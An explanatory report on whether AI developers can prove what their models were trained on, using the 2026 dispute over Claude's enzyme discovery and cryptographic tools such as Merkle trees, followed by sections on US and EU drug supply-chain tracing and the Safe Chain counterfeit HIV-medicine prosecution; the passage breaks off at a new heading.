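# Verifiable attestation of AI training data: can developers prove what their models were trained on?

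## What a claim about training data says and what it takes to check it

The developer that trains an AI model may state that it used certain sources, left others out or paid for the data it took. Such a statement is an attestation if someone other than the developer can test it against evidence. Regulators, writers whose work may be in the data, and downstream users (the firms and people who build on or deploy a model that someone else trained) all have an interest in checking these statements, but mostly they have to take the developer's word. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) observed that customers and regulators were relying on the reputation of well-known companies, and that a developer who reports its own data can falsify the report.

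A dispute from September 2026 shows the difficulty of checking a claim about training data. On 23 September the AI company Anthropic announced that about 950 agents running on its model Claude had searched a DNA database for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Part of it resembled CRISPR, the system used in gene editing. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, replied that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years. The team had not yet published its work but had shared some of it with Claude, and Mestre was concerned that Anthropic had trained later models on that material. Bot Mutiny's blog report *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) quotes the company's answer: Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts", and Anthropic's molecular biology team has no access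 to them.

Mestre has not contradicted this outright. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), he does not allege that Anthropic deliberately took his work and says he cannot demonstrate that it did. Anthropic's statement may well be true, but an outsider has no means of checking it.

Part of the work is defining the terms. "Claude" is the name of a series of models, so the outsider needs to know which version ran the search. "User transcripts" could mean only typed conversations, or also the files that Claude opened on a user's behalf. Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026) reported that Mestre said in an interview that browser or app extensions had given Claude access to parts of his research environment, including project files on Google Drive and messages on Slack. The outsider needs to know whether the term covers such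 files and messages, chats that users agreed to share, or summaries that another model wrote from chats. The outsider then needs a record of everything that went into that version of the model, and a reason to believe that the record is complete. Because of how training works, the outsider cannot get this record from the model.

### Why the finished model does not list its data

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Software splits the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes a probability for each token that might come next. Suppose the text reads "the cell copies its DNA" and the model, given the first four words, assigns "DNA" a probability *p*. The penalty, or loss, is −log *p*, which is near zero when *p* is close to 1 and large when *p* is close to 0. An algorithm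 then calculates which direction to move each weight to reduce the loss, and moves all of them slightly that way. This step is called an update, and in practice each update averages over many passages.

Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text, often trillions of tokens, in a phase called pretraining. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model's weights further with smaller, more selective data, such as sample conversations or answers that people or other programs have scored. A claim that covers only pretraining would leave out the fine-tuning data, where developers are most likely to use conversations.

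Now take the finished weights. They equal the starting weights plus the sum of all the updates:

*W*(final) = *W*(start) + *u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ

The terms of a sum can't be recovered from the total alone, because 12 could be 5 + 7 or 4 + 8, and the weights include no list of the passages behind each *u*. The weights are also far too small to hold the text. A model with 8 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 16 gigabytes, while 15 trillion tokens of English, at about four characters per token, take up about 60 terabytes, almost four thousand times as much.

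Models can sometimes reproduce passages from their training data word for word, but this is unreliable evidence of what they were trained on. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu et al., 2026) points out that a model can memorise a passage without ever producing it, and that even deliberate attempts to extract training text cannot recover all of it. The paper also cites work in which models generated specific passages verbatim although the training data did not contain them. So neither a close match to Mestre's dissertation in Claude's output nor the lack of one would by itself show whether Anthropic had trained on it.

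### Five kinds of claim

Some claims about training data are much harder to check than others. A developer makes an inclusion claim when it says that a given item or source was in the data ("We trained on English Wikipedia"), and an exclusion claim when it says that one was not, as in Anthropic's statement about transcripts. A developer who publishes a list of fourteen datasets and adds that it used nothing else makes an exhaustiveness claim. Quantity claims give amounts ("synthetic text, written by other models, made up 10 per cent of the tokens"), and property claims describe what the data is like ("we hold a licence for every book").

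Inclusion is the easiest claim to establish, because the developer only has to produce the item and show that the training run used it. Exclusion is harder. If a developer claims that the data contains no transcripts, finding one refutes the claim, but checking samples and finding none doesn't confirm it, however many are checked.

A developer trains a model on data *D* and declares that it used data *D′*. A verifier, the party that checks the claim, can search *D′* and find that some item *x* is not there. This shows that *x* is not in *D* only if *D′* contains everything in *D*, which is an exhaustiveness claim. An exclusion claim therefore usually depends on an exhaustiveness claim. Shen and colleagues use the statistical terms precision and recall to make a related distinction. Precision concerns whether the developer really used the data it disclosed, and recall concerns whether it disclosed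 all the data it used. They note that tests for undeclared data exist, but the verifier has to know what to test for, and recall is very difficult to check without a specific suspicion.

Quantity claims have the same weakness, since a percentage depends on the total. If a developer declares 100 billion tokens, of which 10 billion are synthetic, the synthetic share is 10 per cent. If it also used another 100 billion tokens that it did not declare, all synthetic, the true share is 55 per cent, even though every figure for the declared part is correct.

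A verifier who has the text can check some claims about its properties, such as what language it is in, but needs contracts and correspondence to check claims about licences and consent. A book has the same words in it whether or not anyone paid for the right to use it. Shen and colleagues write that querying a model cannot show whether people consented to the use of their data, or whether the workers who labelled it received the pay that the developer reported. They expect that regulators may have to wait for complaints from people who know the facts.

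### Disclosure, audit and attestation

Anthropic's September statement was a disclosure, which readers could believe or not. Disclosures are easy to make, but they have some force because a false one can expose a company to lawsuits or penalties if somebody enforces the rules. Enforcement is very uncertain in the case of California's training data disclosure law.

In an audit, an independent party examines the records and reports on them. Choi and colleagues compare this with Apple's App Store, where a third party checks software for malicious code before customers get it. Readers of an audit still have to trust that the auditor is competent and independent, and that the auditor saw the right records.

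With an attestation, the developer ties the statement to evidence that the verifier can check, such as a signed log, a cryptographic value that the developer published before training, or a mathematical proof. An attestation is often the strongest of the three, but it supports only the exact statement that its evidence bears on, which may be much narrower than the claim in a press release. An auditor with full access to a company's files can learn things that no signature would reveal.

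### The chain from statement to model

Suppose a developer states that the model behind its chatbot learned nothing from user conversations. A customer can rely on this only if three things are true. The statement must accurately describe the dataset, the training run must have used that dataset and no other data, and the run must have produced the model the customer is now using.

A developer can describe its dataset inaccurately without meaning to deceive anyone. A folder labeled "public forum posts" may contain thousands of chatbot conversations that users pasted into forums. The model learns from those conversations, but the developer's inventory doesn't list them, so an auditor who reads the inventory won't find them.

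A developer can show the auditor a clean dataset and train on something else, or on the clean dataset plus an extra month of chats. Choi and colleagues set out to define this problem. In their scheme, a developer trains on a dataset to get the final weights, then gives the verifier a training transcript, which contains the data in order, the settings, and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). A sound test must accept a truthful transcript with high probability. It must also reject, with high probability, a transcript that names any dataset other than the one used, even if it comes from an adversary with a great deal of computing power. The second requirement is harder to meet because fake transcripts can be trivial to make. For example, a dishonest developer could declare that the run started at the finished weights. The verifier has to rule out such histories as well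 as check the arithmetic of plausible ones.

Rerunning all of training would take too much computation to do often, so practical tests check only a sample. In replay, the verifier reruns part of a training run to see whether it gives the recorded result. Choi and colleagues say an efficient test will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the true one in only a few items, and they concentrate on catching large deviations. This may be good enough for a regulator who wants to know whether a developer trained on a huge undeclared collection, but it is much less help to somebody in Mestre's position. A dissertation of 100,000 words comes to perhaps 130,000 tokens, which is about one part in 77 million of a training set of 10 trillion tokens.

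The definition covers only the weights *W*\*, but the customer wants to know about the model they are using. A company may run several models under one product name, or fine-tune a model again after the audit. If last week's update included user chats, a proof about the earlier weights would still be valid, but it would describe a model that is no longer in use. The customer also needs evidence that the weights used to answer a request are the ones the verifier examined.

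One broken link is enough to empty the claim, however strong the others are.

### Hashes, signatures and commitments

Most technical schemes for holding the chain together rely on a few cryptographic tools. The most basic is the hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short value of fixed length. The common SHA-256 function produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two different files that share one. If a developer records a dataset's hash in January, a verifier can hash the dataset again in June and check whether it has changed, even by one character.

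A digital signature ties a file to a person or organisation. The signer holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Using the secret key, the signer computes a value from the file's hash, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the value fits both the file and the key. This shows that the holder of the secret key signed that exact file. It does not show that the file's contents are true, because the signer can also sign a false inventory.

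A commitment fixes a file at a point in time without revealing it. A plain hash also fixes the file, but anyone who guesses the file's contents can confirm the guess by hashing it. The developer therefore hashes the file together with a secret random number, publishes the result, and later shows the file and the number to a verifier, who repeats the calculation. The developer cannot swap the data afterwards because it cannot find a different file that gives the same value. A commitment made before the training run stops the developer from composing a convenient dataset once questions arise, whereas one made a year after the run shows only that the file has not changed since the commitment.

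A training set has millions or billions of documents, and a single hash of the lot would force the verifier to take all of it to check any of it. A Merkle tree gets round this. Take four documents, d1 to d4, write H for the hash function, and let "+" mean joining two values end to end:

```
                 root = H(h12 + h34)
                /                   \
     h12 = H(h1 + h2)         h34 = H(h3 + h4)
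        /        \               /        \
  h1 = H(d1)  h2 = H(d2)   h3 = H(d3)  h4 = H(d4)
```

The developer publishes only the root. A poet later asks whether her poem, d3, is in the set, and the developer sends her two values, h4 and h12. She hashes the poem to get h3, joins it with h4 and hashes the pair to get h34, then joins h12 with h34 and hashes again. If the result equals the published root, she has an inclusion proof, which shows that the poem is in the committed set. She learns nothing about the text of the other three documents beyond the two hashes, and the developer could not have faked the match without finding two inputs with the same hash.

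The proof stays small as the collection grows, because each doubling adds only one hash. For a billion documents, the poet would need 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

Her proof, though, shows only that her poem is in the set the root was computed from. Checking whether the developer trained on that set, and on nothing else, requires the rest of the chain.

### Why a missing file is weak evidence

Merkle trees can also support proofs of absence. The developer sorts the document hashes before building the tree. Say the four hashes begin 1f, 4c, 9a and e0, and an outsider's file has a hash beginning 7b. The developer proves that 4c and 9a sit next to each other in the tree. Since 7b would have to fall between them, the file is not there. (The verifier also needs assurance that the whole list really is in order, either by looking at all the hashes or through a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that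 a statement is true and reveals nothing else.)

This looks like just what an exclusion claim needs, but it has a serious limitation. The SHA-256 hash of the sentence

The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog

begins d7a8fbb3. Put a full stop at the end and the hash begins ef537f25. Hash functions scatter similar inputs on purpose, so that nobody can work backwards from a hash to a file. Two nearly identical files have hashes as unlike as those of two unrelated ones.

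A proof that one exact file is absent is therefore weak evidence that its content is absent. Mestre's dissertation existed in drafts, and its findings might also have appeared in chats, Slack messages or an analysis that Claude helped to write. A developer could honestly prove that the final PDF was not in the training set even if the set contained every one of its findings in different wording. Ordinary data preparation causes the same problem with no intent to deceive, because removing page numbers or changing line breaks produces a new hash.

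An auditor searching training data for particular content needs access to the text, and someone has to decide how similar two texts must be to count as a match. Shen and colleagues call overlap a fuzzy concept and note that a search for a document works better the longer and more distinctive it is. Looser searches, for key phrases or approximate matches, find more copies. In the enzyme dispute, an auditor might search for "jumbotrons", the Copenhagen team's private nickname for the enzymes, near the word "transcriptase". A hit would be a strong lead, but finding none wouldn't rule out a paraphrase that omits the nickname.

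### Who needs what access

Shen and colleagues sort the possibilities into two groups, documentation about the data and access to the data itself, with five levels in all.

| Level | What the developer provides | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Dataset information | Size, sources and processing; whether the data includes synthetic, personal or copyrighted material | Whether the description is accurate |
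| 1b. Supply chain information | Who collected and labelled the data; licences, consent, vendors and contracts | Whether the paperwork covers all the data |
| 2a. Membership access | A yes or no on whether a given document is in the data | Whether the answer is right; reworded copies |
| 2b. Subset access | Samples, portions of the data, or the prompts behind synthetic data | Everything outside the subset |
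| 2c. Full data access | The entire dataset for one or more stages of development | Whether the developer also used other data |

People want different levels because they have different questions. A downstream user who wants to avoid models trained on personal data can start with dataset information, though an ordinary customer has no tools to test it. If the same user wants to know whether a model's high test scores are genuine, membership access is useful because it lets them check whether the test questions were in the training data.

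Shen and colleagues consider a general statement that a dataset contains copyrighted works too vague to be useful to creators, who want to know whether their own books or pictures are included. People whose personal data may be in the dataset have much the same problem. Both groups need at least membership access, but Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires it for people checking on their personal information.

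Regulators need the broadest access to data. To judge whether data represents the population a model will serve, they need a large random sample or the whole dataset. They may also need the whole dataset to verify a developer's statements about personal information. Even membership access doesn't remove the need for access to the data, because a "no" from the developer's search tool is also the developer's claim, and checking it requires access to the data behind the tool.

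Developers have reasons to refuse, since they regard their datasets as trade secrets and the data may contain private information about third parties. Privacy is an acute problem with user transcripts. To look for Claude conversations in a training set, an auditor would ideally compare the set with Anthropic's archive of conversations, but this would mean opening many people's private chats. The auditor could compare hashes instead, without reading the chats, but would find only exact copies.

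Mestre's own proposals, as Sabah reported them, would address the problem earlier. He wants companies to ask for explicit consent, keep the data a model processes in use clearly separate from its training data, and let users audit which connected services an agent can access. If a company stored conversations in a separate system that logged every transfer out of it, an auditor could start with the log, which is far smaller than the training set. The auditor would still have to establish that no data could leave the system without being logged.

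## Drug tracing in the United States: the law and its enforcement record

For decades, the pharmaceutical trade has had to prove where its goods come from. A pharmacist who buys a sealed bottle of pills usually can't tell from the bottle where it has been. Most prescription drugs in the United States go from the manufacturer to a wholesaler and then to a pharmacy, but wholesalers also buy from one another, and each extra sale gives someone a chance to introduce a fake or stolen bottle. A bottle may also be genuine but "diverted", meaning that it has left its approved route. For example, a patient may have kept it in a hot car for a month and then sold it.

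The older remedy was the pedigree, a paper record of a drug's earlier sales. The Prescription Drug Marketing Act of 1987 required some wholesalers to give one to their buyers, but it exempted "authorized distributors of record", those with a continuing relationship with the manufacturer, so the record could have gaps. Florida, California and other states added their own pedigree rules. Paper pedigrees were also easy to forge, since this took only a printer and the names of some plausible wholesalers. A buyer who doubted one had to call the listed companies one by one.

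The Drug Supply Chain Security Act (DSCSA), which became law on 27 November 2013, set a single national standard for tracing drugs. Congress gave the industry ten years to move from paper records of whole batches to electronic records of each package. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces the law.

### One bottle's route to the pharmacy

The label on a bottle of Biktarvy, a once-a-day HIV pill made by Gilead Sciences, carries a product identifier that both people and scanners can read. It consists of a product number, a serial number, a lot number (a lot is one production batch) and an expiry date. Gilead's *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2026) explains that many bottles share a lot number, but the combination of numbers is unique to each bottle.

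When Gilead sells the bottle to a wholesaler, it also sends transaction information, which identifies the package, the date of the sale, the buyer and the seller. It includes a transaction statement, in which the seller vouches for the sale. A wholesaler that resells the bottle to a pharmacy declares, for instance, that it is properly authorized, that it bought the bottle from a company that was too, and that it has not knowingly shipped a suspect product or supplied false information.

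Until November 2023, sellers also had to send a transaction history, which listed every earlier sale back to the manufacturer. People in the trade called the three documents "T3" or the pedigree. Congress let the history requirement lapse because electronic records would replace it. Each company now keeps its own record of the packages it bought and sold. No central database tracks every bottle, so an investigator who wants a bottle's whole route has to piece it together from the companies' separate records.

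The law also requires wholesalers and pharmacies to deal only with authorized trading partners. To be authorized, a wholesaler needs a valid state licence and must report its licences and premises to FDA every year. FDA publishes the reports in an online database, and looking up a company there takes seconds, as Gilead's *Second Amended Complaint* (2021) points out.

If the pharmacist notices that the label has no lot number, the bottle becomes a "suspect product". FDA's *McKesson Corporation Headquarters 2/7/19 MARCS-CMS 565854* (2019), a warning letter to one of the country's largest wholesalers, describes the steps that follow. The company that holds the bottle must keep it apart from stock for sale, investigate it with its trading partners, and keep the records for six years. A buyer can also ask the manufacturer whether the identifier matches one it issued, and the manufacturer has 24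 hours to answer. If credible evidence shows that the bottle is counterfeit, diverted or stolen, it becomes an "illegitimate product". The company then has 24 hours to notify FDA and any direct trading partners who may have received the same product, and those partners must search their own stock.

Nearly all of this relies on records that the sellers write themselves. The identifier shows what the manufacturer put in the bottle, which may not be what is in it now. Unlike European pharmacies, American pharmacies don't have to mark a serial number as used when they hand the bottle to a patient, so the number still looks valid if the patient sells the bottle.

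### Fourteen years of deadlines

The law gave companies until 27 November 2023 to start exchanging package-level records electronically, but many were not ready. In August 2023 FDA announced that it would not enforce the new requirements for a year. In October 2024, shortly before that year ended, it exempted companies that had connected their data systems with those of their direct trading partners, or could document that they had tried. The exemptions ended at different times for different kinds of company, starting with manufacturers. This order made sense because a wholesaler can't check electronic records until a manufacturer sends them.

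| Date | What happened or is due |
|---|---|
| 27 November 2013 | The law takes effect |
| 27 November 2023 | Electronic package-level requirements begin; FDA holds off enforcement for a year |
| 27 May 2025 | Exemption ends for manufacturers and repackagers |
| 27 August 2025 | Exemption ends for wholesalers |
| 27 November 2025 | Exemption ends for larger dispensers |
| 27 November 2026 | Earlier end date of the small dispensers' exemption |
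| 27 November 2027 | Present end date of the small dispensers' exemption |

A dispenser is anyone authorized to dispense or administer prescription drugs, including pharmacies, hospitals and some clinics. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *A Refill on Relief* reported that on 6 August 2026, FDA gave small dispensers another year to comply, less than four months before their deadline. Under FDA's *Exemptions under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act*, a dispenser counts as small only if the company that owns it has no more than 25 full-time pharmacists and pharmacy technicians, so a big chain can't qualify through its small branches. The exemption is automatic and also covers wholesalers' sales to small dispensers.

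Small pharmacies still have to follow the older rules. The National Community Pharmacists Association (NCPA) reminded its members of two of these rules in *Texas dispenser gets DSCSA warning* (2026). Pharmacies must buy only from authorized trading partners and check the packages they receive for a product identifier.

### Four warning letters

FDA investigators who see possible violations during an inspection list them on a Form 483, which they give to the firm. If the firm's answer does not satisfy the agency, it may send a warning letter. The letter carries no fine. It gives the firm 15 working days to explain how it will correct the violations, and warns that failing to correct them may lead to court action, such as seizure of goods or an injunction.

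FDA has sent few of these letters. Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA warns Sterling Distributors for multiple DSCSA violations*, counted three sent to wholesalers in the law's first eleven and a half years: McKesson in 2019, Safe Chain Solutions in 2023 and Sterling Distributors in 2025.

The McKesson letter concerned events in 2016. Three Rite Aid pharmacies in Michigan had received five bottles labeled as containing 100 tablets each of oxycodone, a strong opioid. Someone had replaced the oxycodone with other pills, mostly naproxen, a common painkiller. McKesson's investigation concluded that the swap had probably happened while the bottles were in its hands. Yet FDA found that the company could not show that it had searched its warehouses for more bottles from the same lots, set any aside or warned other customers. A McKesson representative told inspectors that the firm did not treat thefts of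 controlled drugs as covered by the tracing law, although the law's definition of an illegitimate product includes stolen ones.

The same letter describes two medicines that reached another pharmacy chain, Albertsons, with no lot number or expiry date. McKesson's headquarters said it had told its distribution centres to look for more. The Oregon centre denied receiving any such notice, and the company later produced a stock list with unsigned, undated handwritten notes. McKesson may have done more than it could prove, but the law also requires it to keep records of that work.

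Sterling, a Florida wholesaler, lacked necessary licences in three states, according to Eglovitch. A patient returned a product to a pharmacy, and the manufacturer judged from photographs that it was counterfeit. The pharmacy sent it back to Sterling, which passed it on to its own supplier without investigating. Sterling also failed to show that it had answered two subpoenas from the Arkansas pharmacy board, which suspended Sterling's licence to sell medical gas in the state.

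The 2026 letter went to a much smaller business, Pure Indulgence Aesthetics, a medical spa in Southlake, Texas. FDA investigators visited it on three days in December 2025. FDA's *Pure Indulgence Aesthetics MARCS-CMS 723267* (2026), dated 1 April, describes how they compared records of how much Botox the spa had bought from the manufacturer, AbbVie, in about a year with records of how much it had given to patients. The spa had used far more than it had bought from AbbVie. (FDA blacked out the quantities in the published letter.) AbbVie's sales records agreed with the spa's purchase records, so the extra product must have come from somewhere else. The only larger order the spa could document was one it had placed on 2 December, while the investigators were there.

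They also found an unlabelled vial in the trash, with a ring of white powder inside. Laboratory tests identified botulinum toxin, the active ingredient of Botox, but the vial was the wrong shape for AbbVie's product. The manager said she did not recognise the vial. FDA cited the spa for failing to show that it dealt only with authorized trading partners and for handling a product without an identifier.

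The spa replied within days of the inspection that it had appointed a "drug custodian" and had found no harm to patients. FDA rejected the reply, which included no supporting documents and did not explain the missing purchases. The law firm Sidley's briefing, *U.S. FDA Issues First Drug Supply Chain Security Act Warning Letter*, describes the warning letter as apparently the first of its kind to any dispenser, after the agency had concentrated for years on manufacturers and distributors. The investigators made their case by subtracting one total from another, without needing package-level tracing. They could trust the purchase total because AbbVie had its own copy.

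FDA's four letters in more than twelve years are weak evidence of how many firms broke the rules, since FDA finds violations only where it looks. The heaviest penalties have come from a criminal case that also led to the Safe Chain letter.

### False papers for HIV medicines

In August 2020 a patient of White Cross Pharmacy in California opened a bottle of Biktarvy and found a different drug inside. The pharmacy had bought the bottle from Safe Chain, a Maryland wholesaler owned by brothers Charles and Patrick Boyd. Charles texted Patrick on 14 August, "It was from Gentek and sealed," naming the supplier (Weaver, 2026, *Miami Herald*).

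Gilead asked Safe Chain who had supplied the bottle. According to its 2021 complaint, Gilead requested the pedigree at least five times before early February 2021 without receiving it. Gilead alleged that in the same period Safe Chain bought more than 8,000 further bottles of Gilead's HIV medicines from Gentek for over $20 million. Gilead received the pedigree on 22 February 2021, six months after the pharmacy's report.

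Some of the bottles were real Gilead bottles that someone had emptied, refilled with other tablets and closed with a copy of the foil seal. The laboratory most often found quetiapine, an antipsychotic, inside. One patient testified that he took it believing it was his HIV medicine and lost consciousness for 24 hours. Many other bottles had come from patients who sold their medicine. Peter Khaim, who ran a supplier called Boulevard 9229, testified that he bought drugs from patients on the street, took off the pharmacy labels and shipped the bottles in cardboard boxes, once in a diaper box he had found (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Florida, *Owners and CEO of Wholesale Pharmaceutical Company Convicted*).

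Neither kind of bottle could have an honest pedigree, so the sellers made them up. Sunkara (2021), in *Declaration of Susmitha Sunkara*, a sworn statement by one of Gilead's quality directors, compared the papers for several bottles with the company's own records:

| Lot | What the pedigree listed | What Gilead found |
|---|---|---|
| CDFYCA | Gilead sold it to Drogueria Betances, which sold it to Gentek | Gilead sold none of this lot to Drogueria Betances, and Gentek was not that company's customer |
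| CCZCBA | Gilead sold it straight to Gentek, with no date of purchase | Gilead had never sold Biktarvy to Gentek |
| CDGWZA | Gilead sold it to AmerisourceBergen on 19 January 2021 | Gilead had sold the whole lot in July and August 2020 |
| CDSFFA | Gilead sold it to AmerisourceBergen in August 2019 | Gilead did not make the lot until December 2019 |

A pharmacist could have spotted some of these flaws. Gilead sold its HIV medicines to only sixteen U.S. distributors, all listed on its website, and Gentek was not among them. Some papers had blank fields. But a buyer could not have known that Gilead had shipped a particular lot in July rather than January, because that information was in Gilead's files.

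The forgeries also became more convincing over time. Gilead obtained two versions of a pedigree for the same sale. Safe Chain created the first on 8 January 2021, the day it sold the bottles to a pharmacy called The Medicine Shoppe. That version listed an impossible sale from Gilead to Gentek. The version that Safe Chain sent to Gilead added a real authorized distributor between the two companies and filled in the missing address and dates. Data in the PDF file showed that it was created on 19 February, three days before Gilead received it.

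Gilead described another trick, which used a genuine licence. Safe Chain wanted to buy from Rapid's Tex, a Texas company that lacked the licences and FDA registration it needed. Mr. Unlimited, a licensed wholesaler, agreed to appear on the paperwork as the seller in return for up to $1,500 an order. Safe Chain's own purchase orders listed the payment as a "PASS THROUGH FEE". Anyone who checked the immediate seller's licence would have found it valid.

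The owners were less careful in their messages to each other than in the paperwork. *USA v Adam Brosius, Patrick Boyd and Charles Boyd*, by the campaign group Partnership for Safe Medicines, collects some of these messages from the trial exhibits. In August 2020 Charles Boyd told Boulevard the order in which its pedigrees should list companies. When Gilead disputed some of the pedigrees that October, his associate Adam Brosius wrote to him, "wtf just fill in whatever info you want".

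Safe Chain and several other defendants told the court that they had never knowingly sold counterfeits, according to Axios' *Gilead says ring of drug suppliers sold counterfeit HIV medication* (2022). Safe Chain told FDA the same, and said it had kept buying from Gentek because it believed the pharmacies were the source of the problem. A federal jury convicted both brothers in October 2025. By then Brosius had pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud.

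In March 2026 the judge sentenced Charles Boyd to 20 years in prison and Patrick to 18. They had paid more than $92.8 million for over 28,000 bottles between April 2020 and September 2021, according to *Owners and CEO of Wholesale Pharmaceutical Company Sentenced*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of Florida. The Partnership for Safe Medicines lists the case as under appeal. It also reported in its podcast *Safe Chain settles unsafe med case* that Safe Chain had separately agreed to forfeit $2.7 million to settle Gilead's lawsuit.

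Safe Chain was part of a larger trade in which Gilead counted 85,247 counterfeit bottles, worth about $250 million, over two years. Gilead's use of "counterfeit" includes genuine medicine with false papers, according to BioSpace's *Gilead Alleges $250 Million of Counterfeit HIV Drugs Were Sold*.

### Who noticed, and whether the records helped

Patients and pharmacists caught the bottles, usually after a patient had opened one and sometimes after a patient had swallowed a tablet. The pedigree requirement was in force throughout but did not keep the bottles out. Safe Chain's director of compliance repeatedly warned the owners. A second compliance manager testified that the owners told her not to put her concerns in writing.

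FDA did not inspect Safe Chain until April and May 2022, nine months after Gilead had sued. It issued *Safe Chain Solutions, LLC MARCS-CMS 636044* (2023) in June 2023, almost three years after the White Cross complaint. The agency had no record of the required annual reports from Gentek or Boulevard, and Boulevard had given Safe Chain a fraudulent licence. Safe Chain's written procedures included a link to the public database where it could have checked. FDA closed the matter in March 2025 with *Safe Chain Solutions, LLC MARCS-CMS 636044* (2025) because the firm appeared to have corrected the violations. The owners went on trial later that year. The two proceedings were consistent because FDA was judging the firm's present procedures and the jury its past conduct, but a customer who saw only the close-out letter would have had a very incomplete picture of the firm.

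The records were much more useful once somebody had a reason to doubt a bottle. They listed Gentek and Boulevard as suppliers, and Gilead could compare the dates and lots with its own sales. The records were also evidence of a crime, because the brothers' convictions include conspiracy to traffic in medical products with false documentation. ArentFox Schiff's *Safe Chain Shows the DSCSA Is a Compliance Mandate* argues that prosecutors can now use such records, or their absence, to prove what a company knew. That is a fair reading of this case, although much of the proof came from text messages and insiders' testimony.

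In 2020 and 2021 the pedigrees identified bottles only by lot. Serial numbers allow a more precise comparison, as a newer lawsuit shows. In December 2025 a pharmacist helping Gilead bought a bottle of Biktarvy through an online marketplace where pharmacies sell to one another, for $1,999, about 53 per cent below Gilead's list price. The seller was Pain Relief Rx, a licensed pharmacy in Queens, New York. The bottle was dirty, lacked its information booklet and had traces of glue where a patient's label might have been.

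Gilead said it looked up the serial number and found that it had sold the bottle to McKesson. McKesson traced it to a pharmacy in Philadelphia, which confirmed that it had dispensed the bottle to a patient in October. A lot number would instead have led to every pharmacy that had stocked the batch.

If the lawsuit's allegations are true, they also show how little a valid serial number proves. Gilead had issued the number, so a buyer who checked only whether it was genuine would have found that it was. The marketplace admitted only licensed pharmacies and usually hid the seller's name until the buyer had the goods. Gilead's investigator went to the Queens shop during its posted hours and found it closed and mostly empty, and someone who worked nearby said it had not opened for years. The price was probably the best warning, because Gilead sells to all its distributors at the same list price,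 and a pharmacy that bought honestly and resold at half that price would lose money on every bottle.

### Effect on counterfeits, and the cost to small pharmacies

It is hard to say whether the law has reduced the number of counterfeit drugs, because only detected cases are known, and better tracing should raise the number detected even if the true number falls. The HIV medicines case is good evidence that the paper stage of the law could not stop a determined seller. It does not test the electronic system, which has applied to larger dispensers only since November 2025. ArentFox Schiff expects package-level data to make papers harder to fabricate and mismatches easier to spot. The Biktarvy trace supports the claim about mismatches, but it began with a test purchase and a manufacturer willing to pay for an investigation.

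The costs are easier to see. A pharmacy that joins the electronic system needs software, scanning equipment, a data connection with each supplier, and staff who know what to do when a delivery does not match its records. Much of this costs about the same whether the pharmacy handles a hundred packages a day or several thousand, so a small independent shop pays more per package than a chain. This is small pharmacies' main argument for more time. They also have to pay to receive and store the data, although most of it comes from manufacturers and wholesalers.

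The law requires FDA to commission an assessment of whether dispensers with 25 or fewer full-time employees can get the necessary software and hardware, afford to install and maintain it, and fit it into the way they work. FDA must consider the results when it offers alternatives, such as later deadlines or waivers for firms that would suffer undue economic hardship. The agency invited small dispensers to answer a survey by 22 September 2026.

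FDA says it needs the latest delay to finish this assessment, publish it for comment and hold a public meeting. It also wants to make sure patients can still get their medicines, which would be harder if a data fault kept a small-town pharmacy from accepting deliveries. According to ArentFox Schiff, FDA must publish the final assessment within 30 days of receiving it and hold the meeting within 180 days. If the assessment arrives after the end of May 2027, the meeting could lawfully take place after the exemption expires, so another extension would not be surprising.

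One drawback of the delay is that the exemption for small pharmacies probably covers many of the independent pharmacies that, Gilead alleges, the Queens sellers supplied across the country. Exempt pharmacies and their suppliers may keep using their existing methods instead of the package-level exchange until November 2027.

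## Drug verification in Europe: checking each pack against a central record

The European Union checks medicine mainly at the start and end of the supply chain. The manufacturer registers each pack's number in a database before selling the pack, and the pharmacy looks the number up before giving the pack to a patient. Unlike the American system, this check doesn't depend on records of the sales in between.

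The EU adopted the Falsified Medicines Directive in June 2011. It defines a falsified medicine as one with a false identity, source or history, so a genuine drug with forged papers counts. The European Medicines Agency lists four parts of the directive: tougher rules on importing active ingredients, stricter requirements for wholesalers, a common logo for legal online pharmacies, and safety features on packs. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/161* (2016) sets the detailed rules for the safety features and has applied since 9 February 2019. The rules cover most prescription medicines, and the only non-prescription drug on the EU's list is omeprazole, a heartburn drug. Each of their packs must have a unique identifier and a seal or similar device that shows whether someone has opened it.

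### From the factory to the pharmacy scanner

The identifier is a square barcode that holds the same four items as the American one, with a serial number of up to 20 characters. Manufacturers generate the serial numbers with a randomising algorithm, and a counterfeiter's chance of guessing a valid one must be below one in ten thousand. Before the pack goes on sale, the company that holds the medicine's licence uploads the identifier to the repositories, a set of national databases connected through a central hub.

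At the pharmacy, the scanner sends the product code and serial number to the national database. If the database lists that pair as active, the pack counts as authentic. The pharmacist checks the seal and supplies the medicine, and the system marks the number inactive, a step called decommissioning. If the national database doesn't have the number, the hub passes the query to the databases of the countries where the manufacturer meant to sell the pack. An unknown or inactive number raises an alert on the pharmacist's screen. The pharmacist must then withhold the pack and inform the authorities if the check suggests it may be fake.

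Wholesalers have to check only the riskier part of their stock, which includes packs that customers return and packs from another wholesaler that doesn't make the medicine, hold its licence or have a contract to distribute it for the licence holder. They must also check and decommission packs they send outside the EU.

An unknown number is a warning sign only because the database should list every genuine pack. The system therefore relies on the manufacturers' claim that they have uploaded every pack. If one of them forgets to upload a batch, every pack in that batch looks fake.

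### What a copied code can and can't do

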